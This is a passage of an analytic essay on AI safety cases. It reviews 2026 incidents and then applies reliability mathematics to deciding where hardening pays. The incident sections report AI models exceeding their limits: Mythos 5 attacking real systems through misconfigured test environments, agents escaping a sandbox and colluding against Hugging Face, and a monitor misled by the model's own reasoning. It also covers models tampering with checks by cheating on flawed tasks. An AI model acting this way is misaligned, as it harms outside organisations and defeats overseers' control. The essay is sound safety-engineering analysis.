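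The added risk was probably much smaller than if the filters had been off for the public, because 50,000 paid contractors are a small group and Anthropic or its suppliers presumably know who most of them are. But Anthropic did not know about the gap when it made its earlier estimates. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a quiet retroactive increase in the risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though the rating remained no higher than "low".

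In the example safety case, this is the failure in which users face weaker safeguards than the testers did. It should have been easy to find, yet it lasted 11 months. Gilmore and Rowbottom's question for radiotherapy teams, "What ensures that each step happens?", would have been worth asking here. Even a thorough review of how well the filters recognise dangerous requests would not have helped.

### Incidents without an open door

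Harm also came from internet access that was intended. On 4 August, the AI Security Institute reported that it had given Mythos 5 internet access for a security test and that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases. In some, Claude ran commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it got around limits on what it could read. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

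OpenAI's incident in July was different because its models had to break their isolation. They exploited a previously unknown flaw, left the test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents should have been unable to reach the internet or each other, but both kinds of isolation failed.

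It is unclear whether any document OpenAI published before July relied on this isolation to argue that its testing was safe. *Managing frontier AI risk* counts sandboxing, the isolation of a model's working environment, among OpenAI's layers of defence, but it came out four months after the break-in. The proposal for safety cases before training runs came out in September. Isolation was clearly a working assumption of the test, but the evidence does not yet justify calling it a failed claim in a published safety case.

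### The claims and what became of them

The table below compares the main claims and assumptions with what happened. "Listed" and "ranked" refer to what someone had written before Anthropic or OpenAI discovered the failure. Some of this was written after the failure had begun.

| Claim or assumption | Who doubted it, and when | What happened | Listed, ranked or acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test environments had no internet access | Nobody on public record | Seven runs reached real systems between January and July 2026 | Not known to be listed |
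| An alignment assessment would reveal serious misalignment | METR, March 2026 | It gave no warning of behaviour as severe as in the break-ins | Listed and ranked first by METR, not acted on in time |
| Known misalignment would do little harm | Anthropic's own report described such behaviour in February 2026 | Models attacked real organisations | Listed but ranked low, partly acted on |
| Monitoring would catch a misbehaving model | METR, October 2025 | In a later check, one monitor would probably have missed the worst break-in | Listed and ranked "significant", not acted on in time |
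| The biological filters ran wherever they were needed | Nobody on public record | They were off for contractors for 11 months | Not known to be listed |
| OpenAI's test environment was sealed | Not established | Models broke out and entered Hugging Face | Not established |
| The models had not reached the early-warning threshold for automated research | METR, November 2026 | No incident, and the question is still open | Too early to score |

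Some of the support for the risk reports' top claims failed, but none of these events refutes the claims themselves, which concern catastrophes. The August report's limitations don't count as predictions of the break-ins. The fourth limitation, about misalignment that appears only in some situations, describes them fairly well, but Anthropic published it two weeks after disclosing three of the four break-ins.

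METR has the best record in the table. In March it named the alignment assessment as its main disagreement and suspected that Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in ways nobody had yet detected. The January case fits that description, although it was severe and METR had mild misbehaviour in mind. Like the Shuttle study with the foam, METR doubted the right part but did not foresee how it would fail. It worried that a model would recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use, whereas in the worst of the break-ins Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a test and behaved worse. Choosing the right part is still useful to a safety team, because tests that covered more kinds of situation might have caught either problem.

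METR's doubt about monitoring also proved partly right. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the records of the first three incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of what Mythos 5 did, because it was misled by the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. METR had been concerned that a model might not write down its bad reasons, but in these incidents Mythos 5 did write down its mistaken reasons.

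Most of the 12 issues METR raised in its final review of the pilot match no known incident. Anthropic may have fixed some of them, and others concern dangers that have not arisen, so the lack of a match doesn't count against the review. But it does mean that the hits in the table should not be read as a success rate.

### Did ordinary faults come first?

Ordinary operational mistakes caused failures well before any of the subtler arguments about misalignment failed. The filter gap began in May 2025, and the first known break-in through an open connection happened in January 2026. Anthropic believes that none of the four break-ins would have occurred if the partner had isolated the environments as intended.

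In July Anthropic went further and said the first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thought the models had reasonably believed they were in a simulation, and it was somewhat encouraged that the most recent model had stopped once it recognised that a target was real.

Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew much of this. Its researchers had restarted the models partway through the recorded incidents, sometimes after changing the evidence the models saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself usually kept attacking when they ran it again, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and biased in their reasoning.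 It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

The break-ins are easier to understand as a failure of three parallel layers, any one of which could have prevented the harm. The misconfiguration gave the model a way out, the model was willing to attack what it found, and no safeguard blocked it. Developers deliberately turn off the usual safeguards to measure what a model can do. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked each of the first three attacks. A powerful model therefore has the fewest safeguards during a security test, but the February risk report's appendix on monitoring and safeguards has headings for Anthropic's coding tool, code changes and user reports, and none for evaluations.

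The operational fault was by far the easiest to find in advance, because somebody only had to check whether the test machines could reach the internet. Fixing it would have prevented these four incidents, but the behaviour would have remained the next time a model had access, as the British test showed. At Hugging Face, no one had left a connection open. Of the incidents discussed here, only the filter gap was purely operational.

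### Had Anthropic already described the behaviour?

Anthropic says that the incidents were not a new kind of failure and that its system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model, had described milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness. This is mostly right. The February report on Opus 4.6 mentions a model that took risky, unauthorized actions to finish its tasks, which is a fair summary of what went wrong later.

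The dates weaken the claim a little. The January break-in came before the description in the February report, though earlier system cards may have contained something similar. Anthropic's example of biased reasoning, in which a model reasoned its way into price-fixing during a business exercise, concerns Fable 5, which the company released only in June.

The wording is also broad. A statement that a model is sometimes overeager would match almost any incident in which an AI agent did too much. A safety team could not have learned from it that the model might attack a stranger's computer, or that security tests were a particular concern. Anthropic acknowledges that its testing before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

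Anthropic easily produced the behaviour once it had built such an exercise. The table gives the share of runs in which three models showed the behaviour each test was designed to detect.

| Simulated test, built after the incidents | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured security exercise with no permitted solution | about 80% | about 30% | about 30% |
| Task that tempts the model to leave its sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
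| Simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 looked dangerous in the first test and harmless in the third. If Anthropic had built only the third test before release, it would have had no warning. The newer models did better, but they still took some harmful actions, always after saying, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

Earlier signs of the problem would have been hard to pick out. After the incidents, Anthropic sorted the biased reasoning it found in Mythos 5's training records into eight forms. The most common, in which the model reasons that nobody will check for a violation, made up 42 per cent of the flagged episodes. The form that mattered, in which the model reasons that the situation isn't real, made up 0.5 per cent, and a team ranking the eight by frequency would have put it sixth. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before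 the incidents.

Anthropic also came close to acting on the problem. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle and giving up, and one without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. The behaviour was listed and a partial remedy existed, but the difference in test scores was too small to be a strong reason to choose the safer version over the more usable one. Anthropic also says that staff who check flawed training tasks sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

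All of this comes from the company's own account, written after it knew which behaviour had caused the problems. Zvi Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad, but he had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. A less open company with the same problems would have looked better in the table above.

### Misalignment that leaves no incident

Someone who worries about scheming could object that these incidents are the wrong evidence. Clumsy failures leave records, but a model with a hidden aim would avoid anything that looked like an incident until it could succeed, so clumsy failures will always appear to come first in a table of incidents.

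The objection is correct about how little a quiet period proves. Let h be the chance that a model has a hidden dangerous aim, and v the chance that such an aim would have caused an incident that someone noticed by now. If there has been no such incident, the chance falls to

h(1 − v) / (1 − hv)

Suppose h, the chance that a model has a hidden aim, is 5 per cent. If v, the chance that such an aim would have shown itself, is 90 per cent, a quiet period lowers the chance of a hidden aim to about 0.5 per cent. If the model is good at waiting and v is 10 per cent, the chance only falls to 4.5 per cent. v also depends on whether anyone is looking, because the model in the January break-in made no attempt to hide and still went undetected for about seven months.

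The incidents provide weak and mixed evidence about hidden aims. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models pursued a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to conceal what it had done. But when researchers told Mythos 5 that no outside observer would see its answer, it was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm. Analysis of its internal activity also weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure than it claimed that it was in a simulation. This gives some support to METR's concern in October 2025 that a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its behaviour.

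A better answer to the objection is to test the detector directly rather than wait for incidents. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could pass by cheating. In the simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the whole attack in 38 per cent of runs, while the eight ordinary models never did. The test can therefore distinguish a badly misaligned model from ordinary ones, at least when the misaligned model doesn't try to hide. The August report's third claim, that unnoticed pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, rests partly on similar experiments.

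Developers can plant only the kinds of misalignment they have thought of and know how to create. An assessment that caught every planted fault could still miss other kinds, just as the two teams of pharmacists in Colombo could agree and still miss the same failures. A stronger test would use a planted model that hides its aims from reviewers who do not know what to look for. This test would also show how often reviewers raise an alarm about a model that has nothing to hide.

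## How the structure of the argument decides where hardening pays

The weakest part of a safety case is not always the best one to strengthen, even if the safety team knows exactly how likely each part is to fail. The best choice depends on whether the parts are in series or in parallel, and on whether one cause can make several parts fail together. Teams rarely know the exact probabilities of failure, but assuming fixed values makes the effect of structure easy to see.

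### Parts in series

Suppose a safety case rests on four independent claims in series, which hold with probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The chance that all four hold is their product, 0.677.

Engineers measure how much a part matters by its Birnbaum importance, which takes its name from the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum. It is the rise in the whole system's reliability per unit rise in the reliability of one part:

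I = ∂R / ∂r

where R is the reliability of the whole and r that of the part. In series, a part's importance is the product of the reliabilities of all the others.

| Reliability of the part | Birnbaum importance | Whole system after halving the part's chance of failure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.003 |
| 0.95 | 0.713 | 0.695 | 0.018 |
| 0.90 | 0.752 | 0.715 | 0.038 |
| 0.80 | 0.846 | 0.762 | 0.085 |

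Halving the weakest part's chance of failure helps the safety case about 25 times as much as halving the strongest part's. Nearly all of this difference arises because halving removes 0.10 from the weakest part's chance of failure but only 0.005 from the strongest part's. The two parts' Birnbaum importances differ by only about a quarter. If the team could take 0.005 off any part's chance of failure for the same money, the case's chance of holding would rise by 0.0042 if they chose the weakest part and 0.0034 if they chose the strongest.

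The usual advice to fix the weakest link therefore assumes that weak parts are easier to improve. They often are, because nobody has yet removed their easy faults. But the claim that a model has no hidden aims may be both the weakest in a safety case and the hardest to strengthen, whereas someone can quickly check whether a test machine has internet access. The weakest part still limits the whole case, which would hold with a probability of only 0.80 even if the team made the other three claims certain.

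These results change little if the claims are not independent. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) adds up the doubts to get a worst case that holds however the claims are related. Here the doubts add up to 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.36, so the chance that all four claims hold is at least 0.64, and it cannot exceed 0.80. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend adding doubts or multiplying confidences for general use, partly because both methods give very low confidence in the top claim of any large safety case. With 100 independent claims at 0.99, the product is only 0.37.

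### Parts in parallel

Suppose four independent safeguards work in parallel, with failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. A dangerous answer gets through only if all four fail, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Halving any one safeguard's failure probability halves the total, so the team should work on the safeguard whose failure probability is easiest to halve.

A given absolute cut in failure probability helps most when it is made to the strongest safeguard. Lowering that safeguard's failure probability by 0.005 halves the probability that all four fail, while the same cut to the weakest reduces it by only 2.5 per cent. This is because a safeguard matters only when all the others have failed. The other three fail together once in 1,000 times if the strongest is being improved, but only once in 20,000 if the weakest is.

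Real safety cases mix series and parallel structures. In the example case for an AI assistant, parallel safeguards support the filter claim, but the filter and upkeep claims are in series, so the case fails if either is false. If the filter claim has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being false and the upkeep claim has a 1 in 20 chance, further work on the filters would barely reduce the chance that the case fails. Anthropic's biological filters, however good, gave no protection on the contractor platforms where they were not running.

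### One cause that defeats every layer

The figure of 1 in 100,000 assumes that the four safeguards fail independently. If they don't, they could all fail together as often as the strongest one fails, which is 1 in 100. Dependence can therefore make failure 1,000 times more likely in the parallel example, but it could not double the chance of failure in the series example.

Suppose there is a probability c of 0.001 that some shared cause defeats all four safeguards at once. The total chance of failure becomes

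Q = c + (1 − c) × 0.00001

or about 0.00101, roughly 100 times what it was.

| Change | Total chance of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00101 |
| Halve any one safeguard's failure probability | 0.001005 |
| Make one safeguard perfect except against the shared cause | 0.00100 |
| Halve the shared cause | 0.00051 |
| Remove the shared cause | 0.00001 |

The shared cause acts like an extra part in series with the whole group of safeguards. Its Birnbaum importance is almost 1, while the strongest safeguard's is about 0.001. Removing the shared cause therefore helps far more than any amount of work on a single safeguard.

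Testing each safeguard separately would probably not reveal the problem, because the shared cause accounts for only about a tenth of the strongest safeguard's failures and 1 in 200 of the weakest's. The team has to run the same tests against all the safeguards and record which tests defeat several of them. Even then, it can't easily prove that the safeguards share no cause of failure. To be 95 per cent confident that the whole system's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 representative tests with no system failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability such software needs.

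Attackers make a shared cause of failure more dangerous than its average frequency suggests. A universal jailbreak might appear in only one in a million ordinary requests, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

A shared cause can also affect both a model and its monitor, as when Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning misled the monitor too. Bloomfield and Rushby raised a related worry in 2024. They found that company and government frameworks relied on adjusting the AI model instead of adding a separate, well-tested guard, and compared this to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

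### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the independence assumption statistically.

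Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

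However, at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed on two of the inputs. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Programs from different universities also shared failures.

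Programs can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent simply because some inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers didn't copy each other or have the same training. Similarly, some failure modes are harder for every team to list. Suppose that each program has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on the hardest 1 per cent of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two programs both fail on 1 per cent of the hard inputs, or 1 input in 10,000 overall. That is 100 times the rate of 1 in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

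Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment. They complained that the students in it had worked casually on a small problem and that 200 test cases were too few. They also argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

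In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The experiment with six programs had counted faults without measuring whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are very different. A NASA experiment with 20 programs also found that failures were not independent, although it used a development method close to the one the critics favoured and one of the critics took part.

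Knight and Leveson had the stronger case. A stricter process might still produce fewer shared failures, but the critics had no measurements to show it. Voting did help, and Knight and Leveson never said their experiment showed it was useless. In their reply, they report that groups of three programs failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with about 700 for a single program. Multiplying the individual failure rates, which assumes the programs fail independently, would have predicted about one per million. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, far less than it would have if the failures had been independent.

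Majority voting also differs from the way AI companies arrange their filters. A vote among three programs goes wrong if two of them fail, but a dangerous answer has to get past every filter. Some older systems were similarly cautious. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control its signals and turned the lights red if their results differed.

### The experiment with AI programmers

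AI has made the experiment easy to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five AI coding systems, which together used 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 test cases. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the failing programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

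Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the method. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two better programs easily outvote it. Voting mostly protected against unusual mistakes and left the shared ones in place. The 95th percentile was 429 failures for single programs and still 419 for groups of three.

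*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved less than half of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent when the same model wrote all of them. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. This suggests that a developer should not build a monitor from the same model it watches, although results on programming problems are only indirect evidence about monitors.

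### Two lines of argument for one claim

A team can also support a claim with two separate lines of argument, often called legs. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England did this for the software that protects the reactor. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) works out how much confidence a second leg adds.

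Here, a leg of the argument consists of evidence and the assumptions that give it meaning. For example, 4,603 tests without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, but only if the tests resemble real use. A second leg might be a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. This leg assumes that the specification is right.

Let α be the chance that the claim is false even though the evidence is favourable and the assumptions hold, and let p be the chance that a leg's assumptions are false. If r is the chance that both legs' assumptions are false, then at most

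doubt with one leg = α(1 − p) + p

doubt with two legs = α(1 − r) + r

These formulas are deliberately cautious. They treat the claim as false whenever no leg has sound assumptions, and they treat two sound legs as no better than one. The table uses α = 0.1 and p = 0.1.

| Argument | r | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One leg | not applicable | 81% |
| Two legs whose assumptions always fail together | 0.10 | 81% |
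| Two legs with partly linked assumptions | 0.05 | 85.5% |
| Two legs with independent assumptions | 0.01 | 89.1% |

This cautious version allows at most 90 per cent. If two sound legs made the claim certain, two independent legs would give 97.2 per cent.

The formula for two legs also shows where effort helps most. When α and r are both small, cutting either by the same amount raises confidence almost equally, so halving the larger one helps more. With α at 0.10 and r at 0.05, halving α raises confidence from 85.5 to about 90 per cent, while halving r raises it only to about 88. If the team has already tested so much that α is 0.01, with r still at 0.05, confidence is about 94 per cent. Halving α then adds only about half a percentage point, while halving r adds about two and a half. At that stage, the team should look for whatever could make both sets of assumptions false rather than do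 more testing.

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are ever independent. A team that discovers its tests were unlike real use has reason to wonder whether it also misunderstood the requirements when writing the specification. Sandbagging was a shared weakness of this kind in DeepMind's scheming safety case. An argument from the robots' physical limits therefore adds more to RobotCorp's case than another argument from test scores.

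Even the arithmetic for combining two legs is unsettled. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with 95 per cent confidence in testing and 90 per cent in static analysis, which examines code without running it. Multiplying the doubts gives 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 99.5 per cent confidence. They then multiply this by a 90 per cent confidence that the two methods are different enough, and get 89.5 per cent. That is lower than the confidence from testing alone, which is hard to accept because the tests would still count if the methods overlapped. Their lower limit for overlapping arguments is the higher of the two confidences, here 95 per cent.

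But a favourable second leg should sometimes lower confidence. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models one expert's beliefs about a testing leg and a proof leg. With one set of beliefs, each leg alone left a doubt of 12 per cent, and together they left 4.5 per cent. With another set, about 10,000 tests without a failure gave 99.96 per cent confidence, and adding a successful proof reduced it to 96.7 per cent. There, the proof was more likely to succeed if the specification was wrong, so its success made the expert suspect the specification. Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold such beliefs, but a safety team could reasonably react the same way to a suspiciously low score on a test of dangerous abilities.

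### Which alignment techniques fail together?

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the idea of shared failures to methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if they are independent, and 1 in 10 if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compare seven real techniques to get some idea of where they lie between these extremes.

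Three of the seven train a model on feedback or labels from a supervisor. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, and in RLAIF another AI does. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and developers use the results to train a stronger AI. Representation engineering alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

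Dung and Mai judge each technique against seven conditions that could make it fail:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept what the technique costs, including any loss of performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in their development to pretend that they share people's aims.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat a technique that uses one of them to check another.
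- **Spillover:** narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. (Researchers call this emergent misalignment.)
- **Judging:** it is not much easier to judge an answer than to produce one.
- **Generalisation:** what a model learns from alignment training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable and "?" that Dung and Mai could not decide.

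| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
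| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share six failure modes, the most of any pair, and RLHF is vulnerable to five of those. All three techniques are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models, so a developer could adopt them all and believe it had three layers of protection when it had little more than one. Debate and representation engineering share only the problem of generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

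Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, the closest the table has to a shared cause of failure, so progress on it could strengthen all six. Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair with no shared or uncertain failure mode, but that helps little if developers won't pay for Scientist AI.

All of these entries are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. Some entries don't match the paper's text. The table leaves open whether Scientist AI is vulnerable to capability gains, but the text says it is. The text also says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists it as vulnerable to neither. If those two entries matched the text, iterated amplification would have four failure modes instead of two, and would share deception as well as generalisation with representation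 engineering.

A "yes" also means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so it could stand for 1 per cent or 90 per cent. Two techniques with the same "yes" might fail on different models or at different times. Dung and Mai may also have missed a weakness shared by two techniques that have no "yes" in common. Knight and Leveson could measure shared failures because they ran every program on the same inputs and knew the right answers. Developers could do something similar by training copies of one model with different techniques and giving them the same tests, though this would not reveal failures that appear only in much more capable systems.

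## Dividing effort when the weakest part is unknown

A real safety team doesn't know how likely each claim is to fail, so it can only guess which is weakest. How much effort to put into that claim depends on how often such guesses are right and how much the team loses when one is wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety case rests on four independent claims and fails if any of them fails. One claim fails with probability 0.20 and the other three with probability 0.02 each, but nobody knows which is the weak one. The team has four units of effort, and each unit it puts into a claim halves that claim's chance of failure. If the team does nothing, the case fails with probability 1 − 0.80 × 0.98³, or 24.7 per cent.

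With an equal split, the weak claim fails with probability 0.10 and each of the others with probability 0.01, so the overall risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.99³, or 12.7 per cent. The team could instead spend all four units on the claim it suspects is weak. If the team is right, the claim's chance of failure falls to 0.20 / 16 = 0.0125, and the overall risk falls to 7.1 per cent. If the team is wrong, the overall risk is 23.3 per cent, only slightly lower than if it had done nothing.

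Let g be the chance that the guess is right. Spending everything on it leaves an average risk, in per cent, of

7.1 × g + 23.3 × (1 − g)

which is below 12.7 only if g is above about 0.65. The table adds some less extreme plans.

| Units on the guess | Units on each other claim | Risk if right | Risk if wrong | Beats equal shares if the guess is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12.7% | 12.7% | not applicable |
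| 1.5 | 0.83 | 10.2% | 13.8% | 31% of the time |
| 2 | 0.67 | 8.5% | 15.2% | 38% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 7.1% | 18.7% | 52% |
| 4 | 0 | 7.1% | 23.3% | 65% |

A team that guesses at random which of four claims is weakest will be right 25 per cent of the time. If its predictions are even slightly better than that, it can justify putting more effort into the claim it picks, but they would have to be much better to justify putting all its effort there.

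Putting all the effort into one claim is a poor plan even for a confident team, because the first units of effort achieve most of the reduction in risk. The first unit lowers the weak claim's chance of failure by 0.10, while the fourth lowers it by only 0.0125. Splitting the fourth unit among the other three claims barely raises the case's chance of failure if the team guessed the weak claim correctly, and lowers it by about four and a half percentage points if the team guessed wrong.

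A good approximation to the best split is to leave every claim with the same expected chance of failure. Suppose the team thinks its guess is as likely to be right as wrong. Its expected failure probability is then 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11 for the claim it suspects, and 0.05 for each of the others. The number of units for the suspected claim is

x = 1 + ¾ × log₂(0.11 / 0.05)

or about 1.9, which leaves 0.7 for each of the others. The same rule gives one unit for a random guess and 3.1 units for a guess that is right 90 per cent of the time.

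These figures depend on the weak claim being ten times as likely to fail as the others. If its failure probability were 0.05 instead of 0.20, an equal split would leave a risk of 5.4 per cent. Putting all the effort into the weak claim would leave 6.2 per cent, which is worse even though the team guessed right.

### How often the guess is right

The hospital teams' lists covered roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the incidents that staff reported. This coverage rate can't be compared with the 65 per cent needed to justify putting all the effort into one claim, because a team could list all four claims in the example as possible failures and have a perfect hit rate without knowing which was the weakest.

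The evidence on picking the weakest part is thinner and less encouraging. At the British radiotherapy centre, the failures that staff reported most often were not among those ranked highest, and the two London groups would have fixed quite different risks. Nobody appears to have measured how often the writers or reviewers of safety cases pick the claim that later fails.

Until somebody does, a team has little reason to assume that its guess is right more than half the time, and the plans with one and a half or two units on the suspected claim look most sensible. A developer could start building a record by asking each reviewer, before release, to name the weakest claim and put a probability on it. Removing a cause that could make several parts fail together requires no guess, because it helps whichever of them is weakest.

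### Testing before hardening

The team could also use some of its effort to find the weak claim. Suppose one unit goes to a test that identifies a claim as the weakest, and the team puts the other three units into that claim. The overall risk is 8.2 per cent if the test is right and 23.4 per cent if it is wrong. Testing first therefore beats equal shares only if the test is right more than about 71 per cent of the time. This threshold is higher than for the untested guess because the test uses a quarter of the effort.

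The team can lower the threshold to about 66 per cent by hedging, with two units on the claim the test points to and a third of a unit on each of the others. Equal shares may be the wrong comparison, though, because a team whose own guess is right half the time can already reduce the risk to 11.9 per cent by putting two units on the claim it guesses. To beat that, a test has to be right about three quarters of the time. A test is therefore worth less to a team with better judgement.

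Few tests of AI systems are likely to separate weak claims from strong ones that well. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case thought its tests gave only weak support to the claims that mattered. Testing is much more attractive when it takes little effort and gives a decisive result, such as trying to open a website from a test machine that should have no internet access. If a test takes almost no effort, the team keeps all four units of effort, and the test only needs to be better than the team's guess.

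A slightly different problem is how to order several decisive tests when a single false claim is enough to stop a release. Azaiez and Bier (2004), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, give a rule for parts in series, which Butterworth had worked out in 1972. The tester divides the cost of testing each part by its probability of failure, starts with the lowest ratio, and stops at the first part that has failed:

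c₁/q₁ ≤ c₂/q₂ ≤ … ≤ cₙ/qₙ

where c is the cost of a test and q the chance that the part has failed. This order gives the lowest expected cost of finding out whether the whole system works.

A team with no idea which claim is weakest can still use the rule, because it has to give all four claims the same probability of failure, here 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.065. Under the rule, it then runs the shortest test first. If the tests take 1, 5, 20 and 40 days, and we assume the claims are independent, the expected time is about 56 days in that order and 64 in the reverse order. This is a good reason for a developer to check which filters are running before starting a long study of the model's aims.

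Azaiez and Bier also extended the rule to systems that mix series and parallel parts. Ünlüyurt and Boros (2009) showed in *A note on "Optimal resource allocation for security in reliability systems"* that a later version of that extension was incorrect. A team should therefore use the simple rule only for claims in series.

### Waiting to see what attackers use

A company that can't tell which part is weakest could let attackers show it. Böhme and Moore (2010) argue that this can be rational, using a model they call the iterated weakest link. In the model, a defender faces several threats, each with its own defence. It knows what each defence costs but is unsure how much each attack would cost an attacker. In each round, the defender decides which defences to buy, and the attacker then uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. The defender sees which attack was used and can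 block it in the next round.

The table gives their results for an asset worth $1 million and 25 possible threats. The uncertainty σ measures how much the true costs of the attacks differ from the defender's estimates.

| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender can invest only once** | | | | |
| Defences bought | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
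| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | none | none |
| **Defender can add defences later** | | | | |
| Defences bought at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

A defender who can invest only once buys an extra defence when there is a little uncertainty, but gives up when there is a lot, because it would have to buy too many defences to be reasonably sure of including the right ones. A defender who can add defences later buys fewer at the start and accepts some attacks, and it gets a much better return when the uncertainty level σ is 1. If defences require a large, unrecoverable investment, moderate uncertainty is a reason to buy more of them at the start.

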